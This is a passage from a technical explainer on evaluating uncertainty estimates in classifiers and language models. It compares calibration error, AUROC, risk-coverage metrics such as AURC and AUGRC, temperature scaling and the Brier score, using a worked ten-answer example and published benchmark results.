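| C | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0.71 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0.00 | 0.576 |

Measure D is the one that gave 0.52 to the right answers and 0.72 to the wrong ones.

A is perfectly calibrated but can't rank, while B ranks perfectly but is badly calibrated, so neither property implies the other. Perfect calibration does rule out an AUROC below 0.5, because answers with higher confidence are then right more often. A measure can also be perfect at both, as B would be if its two confidences were 1 and 0.

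AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Suppose someone flags every answer whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The curve plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers flagged, at every possible threshold. With C, a threshold of 0.5 flags three of the four wrong answers and two of the six right ones. Drawing straight lines from that point to the corners where nothing and everything is flagged again gives an area of 17/24 under the curve.

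AUROC also partly avoids the problem that nobody can observe the right uncertainty. Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2025), in *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*, proved for two-class problems that a measure reaches the highest possible AUROC exactly when it orders inputs by their true probability of error. Evaluators can compute AUROC without knowing those probabilities, as long as they know which answers were right. But the theorem assumes an unlimited supply of test cases, and it covers only the order of the inputs, not the values the measure assigns to them.

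The highest possible AUROC can be well below 1. If C's 0.8 and 0.4 were the true probabilities of a right answer, no measure could achieve an AUROC above 0.71 on those inputs, because which answers were wrong within each group would be random.

### What rescaling changes

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing rescaling leaves it unchanged. Such a rescaling can still change calibration, which depends on the scores' actual values. If B's confidences changed from 0.99 and 0.90 to 0.51 and 0.50, its AUROC would still be 1, but its ECE would rise to 0.494.

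This makes AUROC usable for scores that aren't probabilities, such as distances or variances. Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) preferred AUROC to ECE partly for this reason and partly because it avoids some of ECE's loopholes. Their benchmark, *URL*, compares eleven ways to attach uncertainty to a network's internal representation of an image.

Temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) proposed for calibrating classifiers, shows the difference. A neural classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before that step, with T chosen using labelled cases that the model has not trained on. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The largest logit remains the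 largest, so the answers and the accuracy stay the same.

With two classes, the confidence in the top answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T)),

where Δ is the gap between the two logits. Suppose a model has a gap of 4 on half its inputs, where it is right 88% of the time, and a gap of 1 on the other half, where it is right 62% of the time. Without scaling, its confidences are 0.98 and 0.73 and its ECE is about 0.11. With T = 2 the confidences become 0.88 and 0.62, and the ECE is almost zero. The AUROC is 0.67 in both cases, because dividing both gaps by 2 can't make the smaller one larger than the other.

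With more than two classes, the confidence depends on the gap to every rival class:

1 / (1 + Σ e^(−Δ_j/T)).

The order of two inputs can then change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a three-class example in which two inputs have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3. This happens if the top class's logit is 1 above both others for the first input, and 0.1 above one and 3 above the other for the second. Raising T to 3 increases the sum in the formula from 0.74 to 1.43 for the first input, but only from 0.95 to 1.34 for the second, because one of the other classes was already almost level with the top class and its term could grow very little.

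The same paper holds that such reversals affect only a "vanishingly small" subset of inputs. Measurements suggest the effect is small but not negligible. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied temperature scaling to three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. AUROC fell in all six combinations, by between 0.002 and 0.018. When they instead chose the best T for ranking using the test images, AUROC rose by less than 0.003. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) also tunes T for ranking, though on separate labelled data, and notes that T has no effect on rankings by the largest logit or by the gap between the top two logits.

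Scaling can affect ranking much more if another computation follows it. Suppose an ensemble of two networks judges two cases. Both networks give the first case 0.8, and they give the second 0.999 and 0.58, so the averages are 0.80 and 0.79. Applying T = 2 to the averages keeps that order, but applying it to each network before averaging gives 0.67 and 0.75, which reverses the order. On twelve text-classification datasets, *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) found that scaling after averaging left its ranking metrics unchanged, while scaling before averaging consistently improved AUROC. Its AUROC measures how well the probabilities separate each class from the others, which is related to, but not the same as, how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

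Another case is language models, where the temperature affects which answers are sampled and so how much they agree. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, sampled ten answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and used the entropy of the groups as the uncertainty. For the model Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing the default temperature of 1 with a fitted one raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.849 on trivia questions and from 0.590 to 0.707 on questions about a supplied passage. These figures score the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next word. Temperature doesn't change that answer, so the gain came from better uncertainty estimates rather than better answers. Calibration also generally improved across their experiments.

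### The argument for putting ranking first

Many people who build uncertainty measures treat ranking as the more basic requirement. The argument for this has four steps.

1. If a measure ranks well, labelled data can turn its scores into calibrated probabilities.
2. If a measure gives two cases the same score, no rescaling can separate them.
3. So miscalibration is cheap to repair, while poor ranking calls for a different measure.
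4. So someone choosing between measures should compare their ranking first and calibrate the winner afterwards.

B illustrates the first step, because Foster and Hart's correction changes its scores of 0.99 to 1 and its scores of 0.90 to 0. The correction needs only a modest amount of data, since with 100 labelled answers at a given score, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is at most five percentage points.

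However, the repair has to be flexible enough. If B came from a two-class model, temperature scaling could lower its ECE only from 0.366 to about 0.35, because it cannot bring the confidence in a top answer below 0.5. A table that maps each old value to its observed accuracy can assign confidences below 0.5.

A illustrates the second step. Rescaling cannot improve on its constant 0.6, so someone would have to find something in the questions that distinguishes the ones the system gets wrong.

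These two steps seem right, but they don't quite justify AUROC. Measure D has the worst possible AUROC, yet the same kind of table would make it perfect by replacing its 0.52 with 1 and its 0.72 with 0. Or suppose a measure gives 0.5 to all six right answers, 0.2 to two of the wrong ones and 0.8 to the other two. Its AUROC is 0.5, no better than A's, although its three values separate right from wrong completely. The argument instead favours a measure whose values distinguish cases with different chances of being right.

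Zhu and colleagues discuss grouping loss, which fits this better. It is large when cases with the same confidence have very different true probabilities. They add that a measure could have low grouping loss and still give wrong answers more confidence than right ones, as D does. Such reversals are probably uncommon in classifiers, and a low AUROC usually means that the scores contain little information, but it is still worth plotting accuracy against the score before discarding a measure.

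### Three objections

The repair may stop working when the data change. Suppose someone repairs B using records from one hospital, and the repair changes a confidence of 0.90 to 0. If half the answers with an original confidence of 0.90 are right at a second hospital, the repaired confidence is badly wrong there, even though the order is still useful. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments by Ovadia and colleagues in which calibration methods generally did worse on shifted data.

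But such changes can also worsen ranking. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet110, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images with 15 kinds of corruption. Its AUROC fell from 0.908 on clean images to 0.795 on corrupted ones. Some failures that look like bad calibration are also failures of ranking. Heiss and colleagues point out that a network can be calibrated on average while being overconfident on inputs far from its training data and underconfident on familiar ones. Using one temperature for all inputs can't correct both errors. The measure would have to rank the unfamiliar inputs as more uncertain relative to the others.

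Another objection to choosing a measure for its ranking is that a rank is little help to someone who sees only one case. A patient deciding whether to have an operation can't do much with the information that the diagnosis is more certain than 70% of the hospital's other diagnoses. If nearly all the diagnoses are right, even the least certain may be safe to act on. The patient needs to know how likely the diagnosis is to be right. This is a good reason to calibrate a measure before showing its output to anyone, but the measure can still be chosen for its ranking. The objection is stronger when there are no labelled data, because the measure then can't be calibrated.

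AUROC also gives no guidance on where to set a threshold. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and declining to answer costs c. Zhu and colleagues give the optimal policy, known as Chow's rule: answer only when the true probability of being right is at least 1 − c. With c = 0.3, the threshold is 0.7. Someone who applies it to the ten answers and takes each measure at face value gets these results:

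- A: decline everything, at a cost of 3
- B: answer everything, including the four wrong answers, at a cost of 4
- C: answer the five cases at 0.8, one of them wrong, and decline the rest, at a cost of 2.5

B ranks the cases best but gives the worst result before the repair. After the repair, B's user answers the six cases B gets right and declines the four it gets wrong, for a total loss of 1.2. Good ranking therefore helps people only if they can calibrate the scores or use labelled cases to choose the threshold.

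### When calibration methods damage ranking

Many calibration methods change how the model trains rather than rescaling a finished model, which makes calibration and ranking harder to handle separately. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class to slightly below 1. Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies with high confidence.

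Zhu and colleagues tested these and other calibration methods on four kinds of network with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on one network with the much larger ImageNet collection. Each CIFAR result is the average of three training runs. They compared the methods with a baseline that used the maximum confidence of normally trained networks. The methods reduced calibration error. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet110, mixup lowered ECE from 0.041 to 0.030, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.908 to 0.869. Label smoothing lowered AUROC further, to 0.819. The ImageNet results followed a similar pattern.

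Their explanation is that these methods lower confidence on right answers along with wrong ones. That reduces average overconfidence, but right answers become underconfident and overlap more with wrong ones. For mixup and label smoothing, overall ECE improved while ECE on the right answers alone got worse. The methods must also have lowered confidence unevenly, because applying the same increasing function to every confidence would have left the order, and therefore AUROC, unchanged.

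The drop in AUROC varied by method and dataset. Focal loss cut ECE on the same network from 0.041 to 0.016 and left AUROC practically unchanged, at 0.907. The drops were mostly smaller on CIFAR-100, where label smoothing lowered AUROC from 0.850 to 0.829 on ResNet110.

How the methods compare also depends on the threshold. Zhu and colleagues report the share of wrong answers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of right ones. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet110, this share was 45.0% for the baseline and 41.2% for mixup, so mixup caught more errors at that threshold despite its lower AUROC. Mixup also lowered the share on the other three networks. Label smoothing hardly changed the share on ResNet110, so most of its damage to ranking must occur at stricter thresholds, where the system would answer fewer questions. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that a given user would never choose.

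These results don't show that calibration and ranking have to conflict. Zhu and colleagues also tried two training techniques that look for flat minima, which are weight settings where small changes hardly affect the network's performance. One averages the weights during training, and the other trains the network to perform well even when its weights are shifted slightly in the direction that hurts performance most. Together they raised AUROC on ResNet110 from 0.908 to 0.938 and cut ECE from 0.041 to 0.005. Both metrics also improved in most of their other comparisons. They had noticed that AUROC starts to fall in the last phase of ordinary training while accuracy is still rising, and the flat-minima techniques greatly reduced this decline.

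### Reasoning models and medical images

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare calibration and ranking on newer systems. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) collects 347,496 worked answers from six open-weight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The questions cover medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. The paper compares more than ten methods for predicting whether the final answer is right, most of them small models trained on the text of the reasoning or on the reasoning model's internal states. Another language model judged the open-ended answers, and its errors could bias AUROC.

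They plot calibration, as 1 − ECE, against AUROC and report a "persistent trade-off" between the two. The evidence is thin. The best ranker, a text classifier called ETTIN, had an AUROC of 0.672 and an ECE of 0.160. The best-calibrated method, a version of ETTIN that also represents how the reasoning divides into steps, had 0.670 and 0.148. Both differences are within the variation they report across the six models. Across all the results, good ranking and good calibration tend to go together. The two methods with the lowest AUROC, 0.598 and 0.603, also had the highest ECE, 0.197 and 0.279. The second of these asked the reasoning model to state its confidence.

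In their preliminary experiments, tuning the methods for AUROC alone often produced very poor calibration, so they tuned for a mixture instead, with a weight of 0.6 on AUROC and 0.4 on 1 − ECE. Poor calibration is expected in this case because AUROC does not depend on the scale of the scores. The published comparison therefore covers only methods already tuned for both, which may hide a conflict between ranking and calibration.

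*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) shows the conflict more clearly. It tests eight uncertainty measures on twelve models, using 1,680 multiple-choice questions about eight kinds of medical image. Label NLL, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its chosen option, was among the best rankers on 11 of the 12 models, but on several it was also among the worst calibrated. On the model Molmo-72B, Label NLL had the highest AUROC of the eight measures, 0.598, with an ECE of 0.346. A measure of how widely the meanings of sampled answers spread had the lowest ECE, 0.108, but was worse at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.550.

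Part of this conflict may come from how the researchers put the scores on a common scale. Several of the measures have no upper limit, so the researchers rescaled the scores using the lowest and highest values observed. This means one extreme score can change all the others. If the lowest score is 0 and the highest is 10, a score of 2 becomes a confidence of 0.8, but if the highest is 20, it becomes 0.9. AUROC is the same either way. The ECE figures therefore partly reflect the rescaling, and a conversion fitted to labelled cases might have reduced them considerably.

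Such a conversion may fail when the questions change. Fazla and colleagues also replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the options is correct", making that the right answer. Accuracy fell by between 12 and 33 percentage points, but average uncertainty rarely rose to match. ECE increased for every model and measure, by as much as 0.387. A conversion fitted to the original questions would have failed here because similar scores now corresponded to fewer right answers.

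Ranking was also weakest on the types of image where errors were common, which is where the doctors would need it most. For the most accurate model, all eight measures ranked its answers best on MRI scans, where it got 69% of questions right. On tissue slides and endoscopy images, where it got about a third right, AUROC was roughly 0.6 or lower.

### Why papers should report both

Fazla and colleagues recommend choosing a measure by its ranking ability if a system will decline uncertain questions, and by its calibration if clinicians will see the number. This is sensible, but the same system often does both, and a paper's readers may have either use in mind. ECE alone can't distinguish A from C, and AUROC alone can't distinguish B from its repaired version. Lamb and colleagues criticise earlier work on uncertainty in language models for largely ignoring calibration, while the image-classification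 studies often neglected ranking instead.

It would also help to report ECE before and after fitting the same simple conversion to every measure on separate labelled data. A high ECE that disappears after the conversion is a minor fault for anyone who has such data. If ECE stays high, or rises again when the test data come from another source, the measure is harder to use as a probability.

Accuracy should be reported alongside both numbers, because AUROC depends on which errors the system makes. Suppose a better version of the system in the running example corrects the three wrong answers that C rated at 0.4, while C's confidences stay the same. Nine of the ten answers are now right, but C's AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.22, because C rated the only remaining error at 0.8. A user would be better off with the new answers, even though C is now much worse at finding the system's mistakes. Someone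 who plans to decline uncertain questions would also want a risk-coverage curve, which shows how the error rate among accepted answers changes as the system answers more questions.

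## Selective prediction: catching errors by declining to answer

A hospital might let a model label a scan on its own only when the model's uncertainty is below a threshold, and send every other scan to a radiologist. Nobody checks the scans the model labels, so its errors on them go undetected. For this use, an uncertainty measure should leave as few undetected errors as possible at any given coverage, which is the share of cases the system answers. This coverage is unrelated to the set coverage of conformal methods.

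The selective risk is the error rate among the accepted answers:

selective risk = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted.

With a useful measure, a looser threshold raises both coverage and selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots one against the other for every threshold. To summarise it in one number, evaluators sort the N answers from most to least confident and compute the area under the curve,

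AURC = (1/N) Σ R_k,

where R_k is the selective risk when the system accepts the k most confident answers. Lower is better. The four measures from the running example give these results on the ten answers:

| Measure | Risk at 50% coverage | Risk at 80% coverage | Risk at 100% coverage | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.113 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.271 |
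| D | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.738 |

All four have the same risk at full coverage, because the system answers everything regardless of the measure. B's AURC is above zero even though its ranking is perfect, because only 60% of the answers are right and any higher coverage must include wrong ones.

A's answers are all tied, so no threshold can accept exactly half of them. For the table, we assume that the system chooses at random among tied answers. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of confidence scores for image classifiers, handles ties the same way, so that the result doesn't depend on the order in which tied answers are stored.

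### Why the classifier has to be part of the test

C's AUROC fell in the previous section when the system corrected three of its errors. AUROC can also rise when a system makes more errors. Suppose someone retrains the system to improve C, and it now gets answers 5 and 6 wrong as well, with a confidence of 0.1 in each. Accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, but AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.92 because the two new errors are easy to spot. AURC gets worse, rising from 0.271 to 0.342.

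Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, pointed out that this problem affects many published comparisons. Some methods for producing confidence scores add a term to the training loss or switch off random parts of the network, and this changes which answers the classifier gets wrong. AUROC uses those wrong answers as its labels, so each method ends up with its own test set. They argue that preventing errors and detecting them both serve the same goal, which is to avoid "silent failures", and that evaluators should judge a measure and its classifier together. They set three requirements for evaluation:

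1. It should use a single standard score that works for any measure and reflects the measure's effect on the classifier.
2. It should cover a wide and realistic range of causes of error, including several kinds of change in the data.
3. If the purpose is to detect a classifier's errors, it should test the measure on those errors, and not on a substitute such as whether an input comes from a new source.

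Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the score. One of their cases is ConfidNet, a small network trained on top of a classifier to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class. Its developers had reported a better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than a baseline that uses Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this, but found that dropout also made the classifier more accurate. The baseline did better on AURC, by 0.067 to 0.073 on CIFAR-100 and by a very small margin on CIFAR-10.

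### A benchmark for four research fields

Researchers on misclassification detection, out-of-distribution detection, selective classification and predictive uncertainty had mostly tested their measures separately, although many said they wanted to catch a classifier's errors. Jaeger and colleagues compared measures from all four fields on six image collections, which range from house numbers to tissue slides and wildlife photographs. Besides ordinary test images, the benchmark includes:

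- images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of intensity
- new varieties of known classes, such as an animal breed missing from the training data
- classes that the classifier never saw in training.

They tested the measures on convolutional networks and some of them on a vision transformer as well, usually averaging over five training runs.

No published method beat the maximum-confidence baseline across this range. The baseline, either plain or averaged over 50 dropout runs, was best or close to best on all the ordinary test sets and under every kind of change except new classes.

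The plain baseline was sometimes well behind the best method. On the tissue slides, with a convolutional network, its AURC was worse (0.0101) than that of ConfidNet (0.0050) or DeepGamblers (0.0041), a method that trains the classifier to reserve some of its probability for declining. But the DeepGamblers score did much worse than the baseline on slides from a new source (0.218 against 0.143), and ConfidNet did much worse on the wildlife photographs (0.143 against 0.062). The baseline had the advantage of never failing as badly as the others did outside their best cases.

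Earlier papers may also have underrated the baseline because of rounding. Computers usually store these probabilities with 32 bits, so a probability very close to 1 becomes exactly 1, which creates ties among the most confident answers. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the baseline's AUROC was 0.859 with 32 bits and 0.949 with 64.

Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, tested nine uncertainty measures on a classifier that sorts sentences in several languages into simple and complex. The baseline, maximum confidence, was competitive on text like the training data but less reliable on other kinds of text, where measures based on dropout did better. Declining to classify the most uncertain 10% of sentences raised macro F1, an accuracy score that gives both classes equal weight, from 0.81 to 0.85.

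Jaeger and colleagues tried an existing algorithm that uses labelled data to find the threshold with the highest coverage at which the selective risk will very probably stay below a chosen limit. With ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 and a limit of 15%, the risk stayed below the limit on ordinary test images but began to exceed it when the images were corrupted.

### Catching errors and spotting unfamiliar inputs

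The third requirement is aimed at research on out-of-distribution detection, where evaluators usually test whether a measure separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. It may correctly label an ape of a breed missing from its training data and mistake a bear of a familiar breed for an ape. A measure that rejects the first image and accepts the second has separated familiar from unfamiliar perfectly, but the user loses a right answer and receives a wrong one.

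The confusion also causes trouble for people who do want to find unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier's uncertainty about the label is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. A network trained only on cars and trucks may confidently call a dog a truck, while a familiar but ambiguous image can leave it very uncertain. Measuring the distance between an input's features and those of the training data doesn't solve the problem, because the network may never have learned the features that would set the unfamiliar input apart. When they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and used such a distance to pick out photographs of dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance.

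Measures designed for one goal can therefore do badly at the other. In the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, out-of-distribution detection methods did best when the new classes came from a completely different setting, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Most of that advantage disappeared when the new classes resembled the old ones. Simple baselines did much better on corrupted images and new varieties of known classes. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) also found that out-of-distribution detection methods were poorly suited to catching errors.

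The two goals overlap when an input belongs to none of the classes the system knows, because any answer is then wrong. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring separately how familiar the input is and how likely the answer is to be right, and accepting the answer only if both scores pass their thresholds. Its version of AURC counts every accepted unfamiliar input as an error. In one comparison, training on images with patches pasted in from other images made the system better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but worsened AURC on familiar ones, and ordinary training did better on the combined score. Adding a second score helped considerably with very unfamiliar inputs but only slightly with inputs that resembled the training data.

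The combined score is somewhat optimistic because evaluators use the test labels to choose the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage. A user has to fix both thresholds beforehand.

### Five requirements for a summary score

Two years after recommending AURC, Jaeger and some of the same colleagues argued against it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, give five requirements for a score that covers all thresholds:

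- It should depend on both the classifier's accuracy and the measure's ranking ability.
- It should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same (monotonicity).
- Its assessment of the ranking should reflect how many swaps separate it from the best possible order, as AUROC does (ranking interpretability).
- It should work for any confidence score, including scores that don't come from the classifier's probabilities.
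- It should allow other definitions of error than right or wrong.

They judge that AURC fails monotonicity and ranking interpretability because it gives too much weight to confident errors. Suppose a system gets one of ten answers wrong. If the wrong answer is the most confident one, the system accepts it at every level of coverage, and the selective risk is 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on to 1/10. AURC is the average of these ten values, 0.293. If the wrong answer is the least confident one, the selective risk is 0 until full coverage, where it is 1/10, and AURC is 0.01.

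Their replacement, AUGRC, averages a different quantity, which they call the generalized risk:

generalized risk = wrong answers accepted / all answers, accepted or not.

The single error now adds 1/10 at every coverage level where the system accepts it. Averaged over all coverage levels, this comes to 0.10 if the error is the most confident answer and 0.01 if it is the least confident.

| Position of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
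|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.021 | 0.02 |
| 10 (least confident) | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Moving the error up one place always adds 0.01 to AUGRC, but it adds 0.10 to AURC at the top of the list and about 0.01 at the bottom.

This uneven weighting can make AURC rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose system X gets eight of ten answers right, and its two errors are its most confident and least confident answers. System Y gets seven right, and its errors are its fourth, fifth and sixth most confident answers. X is more accurate and also ranks its answers better, with an AUROC of 0.50 against 0.43. But Y has the better AURC, 0.259 against 0.303. X has the better AUGRC, 0.11 against 0.18.

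With many answers, and writing a for accuracy,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

A rise in either AUROC or accuracy lowers this value, so AUGRC is monotonic. If someone sets the threshold at the confidence of a randomly chosen answer, AUGRC is the probability that another randomly chosen answer is wrong and the system accepts it.

The two metrics rank measures A to D in the same order. Their AUGRC values are 0.22, 0.10, 0.17 and 0.34, so B is again the best, followed by C, A and D. Each value is 0.02 higher than the formula gives because of how the sum treats a small sample. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) instead joins the points of the curve with straight lines, which removes the difference and changes the 0.10 and 0.01 for a single error to 0.095 and 0.005. The adjustment equals the error rate divided by 2N, so it can't change the order of two measures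 on the same classifier, but it might when the classifiers differ in accuracy.

Traub and colleagues reused the 2022 benchmark to rank 13 confidence scores on the ordinary test images with each metric. The top three differed between the metrics on five of the six data sets. On CIFAR-10, for example, AURC placed entropy with dropout fifth and the DeepGamblers score eighth, although DeepGamblers was more accurate and ranked its predictions better. AUGRC placed DeepGamblers third and entropy with dropout seventh. Much of the difference came from a few of DeepGamblers' 446 errors, made with high confidence on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

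The practical effect was smaller than the five changes suggest. On all six full test sets, the score that came first under AURC also came first, or tied for first, under AUGRC. The earlier benchmark's main result also held under AUGRC, where no method consistently beat maximum confidence.

### The case for AURC

A patient whose scan the system has labelled wants to know how often such labels are wrong. Selective risk measures this, and AURC averages it over all levels of coverage. Generalized risk is less useful to this patient because a system can lower it simply by declining more scans. Traub and colleagues accept selective risk for a system with a fixed threshold, but they object to averaging it over thresholds because, until someone chooses a threshold, the rejected cases matter too.

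The weight that AURC gives to an error has an exact form, which Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive. Let G be the share of answers that are no more confident than the wrong one. The system accepts the wrong answer at every coverage c above 1 − G, and there it contributes in proportion to 1/c. Adding up these contributions gives

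∫ dc/c from 1 − G to 1 = −ln(1 − G).

AURC gives an error a weight of 0.7 in the middle of the confidence order, 2.3 at the 90th percentile and 4.6 at the 99th. The weight averages 1 over all answers, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with the weight shifted toward confident errors. AUGRC weights an error by G, which rises only from 0.90 to 0.99 between those two percentiles.

A user who will accept only a small share of the answers has good reason to prefer the steeper weights. Among the three most confident answers, Y makes no errors and X makes one, so AURC's ranking of Y above X is right for this user. At 90% coverage, X makes one error in nine answers and Y makes three, so AUGRC's ranking of X above Y is right. The disagreement over monotonicity is therefore partly about which thresholds people will use.

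Confident errors are a particular concern in security. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) evaluates Android malware detectors over 30 months using excess AURC, which is a detector's AURC minus that of a perfect ranking with the same accuracy. One detector's errors were concentrated among the apps that looked most typical of the training data, so analysts who reviewed only the unusual ones would have missed them. The detector with the best F1 score never had the best excess AURC, however many apps the analysts could label each month. Traub and colleagues object that the subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy.

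Perhaps the best argument against AURC is the CIFAR-10 result, where doubtful labels strongly influenced the comparison. Evaluators who use AURC should at least look at the most confident errors before trusting a small difference.

Like AUROC, both metrics include thresholds that a given user would never choose. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) shows with an example from its own experiments that a method can do best at 50–70% coverage and have a good area under the curve but still do worse than its rivals at 80%. AURC is still widely used, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls it a popular summary metric. *ShiftGuard* reports AURC together with the selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage, so readers can check the figure closest to their own use.

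### Unequal errors and scarce labels

In their usual form, AURC and AUGRC treat a wrong drug dose and a slip in a practice algebra problem as equally bad. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give each of 15,000 questions its own cost of error, L. A right answer earns 1, and so does declining a question that has no definite answer. Declining an answerable question costs 2. For an answerable question, the best policy is then to answer when the probability of being right is at least

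(L − 2) / (1 + L).

This threshold is 0.5 for an error with a penalty of 5 and 0.9 for one with a penalty of 29, so a single confidence threshold can't suit both cases. UtilityAUC replaces the error rate in the curve with the average gain or loss. It then rescales the area so that the best possible system on the same questions would score 1 and the worst would score 0.

Among 20 language models, higher accuracy often did not mean higher utility. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 62%, but Gemini had the higher UtilityAUC, 0.82 compared with 0.73. Gemini declined 92% of the questions that had no definite answer, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined 62%. Letting models reason before answering raised accuracy in every case tested but also made them decline less often. With reasoning, MiMo V2.5's UtilityAUC fell from 0.75 to 0.69.

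These results depend heavily on the design of the benchmark. Half the questions have no definite answer, which rewards cautious models. The costs come from language models' comparisons, a selection of which humans checked. The main comparison also records only whether a model answered or declined, so it tests the decision to decline and is weak evidence about graded uncertainty scores. AUGRC can also account for unequal costs, since it allows any definition of error, but someone still has to supply the costs.

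Comparing measures in this way also takes many labels. Two classifiers that give the same answers have equal accuracy, which needs no labels to establish. Their AUGRC can still differ, because they may rank the same errors differently by confidence. In 108 comparisons on nine data sets, Kuboyama found that labeling only the cases where the classifiers disagreed always showed which was more accurate, but never which had the better AUGRC. With pretrained image classifiers and a pool of 10,000 images, finding the best confidence score required labeling 68–91% of the pool. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of the best reduced this to 50–67%.

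## Proper scoring rules and usefulness for decisions

ECE cannot distinguish measure A from measure C, and AUROC cannot distinguish B from its repaired version. A proper scoring rule is sensitive to both differences. It penalizes each forecast based on the stated probability and the outcome, and forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe.

A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on the stated probability p and the outcome x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition: a rule is proper if no p has a lower expected penalty than the true probability q, and strictly proper if every other p has a higher one.

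The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average of (p − x)². Someone who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared gap is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Seidenfeld's forecaster, who could improve ECE by reporting 80% while believing the chance was 10%, would raise the expected Brier penalty for that day from 0.09 to 0.58.

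The Brier score needs the square because the plain distance |p − x| can reward unjustified certainty. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, the philosopher James Joyce considers someone who thinks a die is fair and so gives a probability of 5/6 to each of six statements: that face 1 will not come up, that face 2 will not, and so on. Under the plain distance, this person's expected penalty is 0.28 per statement. Being certain of all six would lower it to 0.17, even though one of them must be false. Under the Brier score, 5/6 has the lower expected penalty, at 0.14 against 0.17 for certainty.

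Another strictly proper rule is the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. In machine learning it is called the negative log-likelihood. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer with confidence 0.99 receives a penalty of 4.6 under the log score and 0.98 under the Brier score, and a wrong answer with confidence 1 makes the log score infinite.

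### Reliability, resolution and outcome uncertainty

Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. Group the answers by stated confidence, and write a for overall accuracy. Then

Brier = Σ (n_g/n)(confidence_g − accuracy_g)² − Σ (n_g/n)(accuracy_g − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first sum is called reliability, although lower is better. It is the squared version of ECE. The second is resolution, which is higher when the groups differ more in accuracy. The last term, outcome uncertainty, depends only on how many answers are right.

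| Measure | Reliability | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.324 |
| C | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.346 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.346 |

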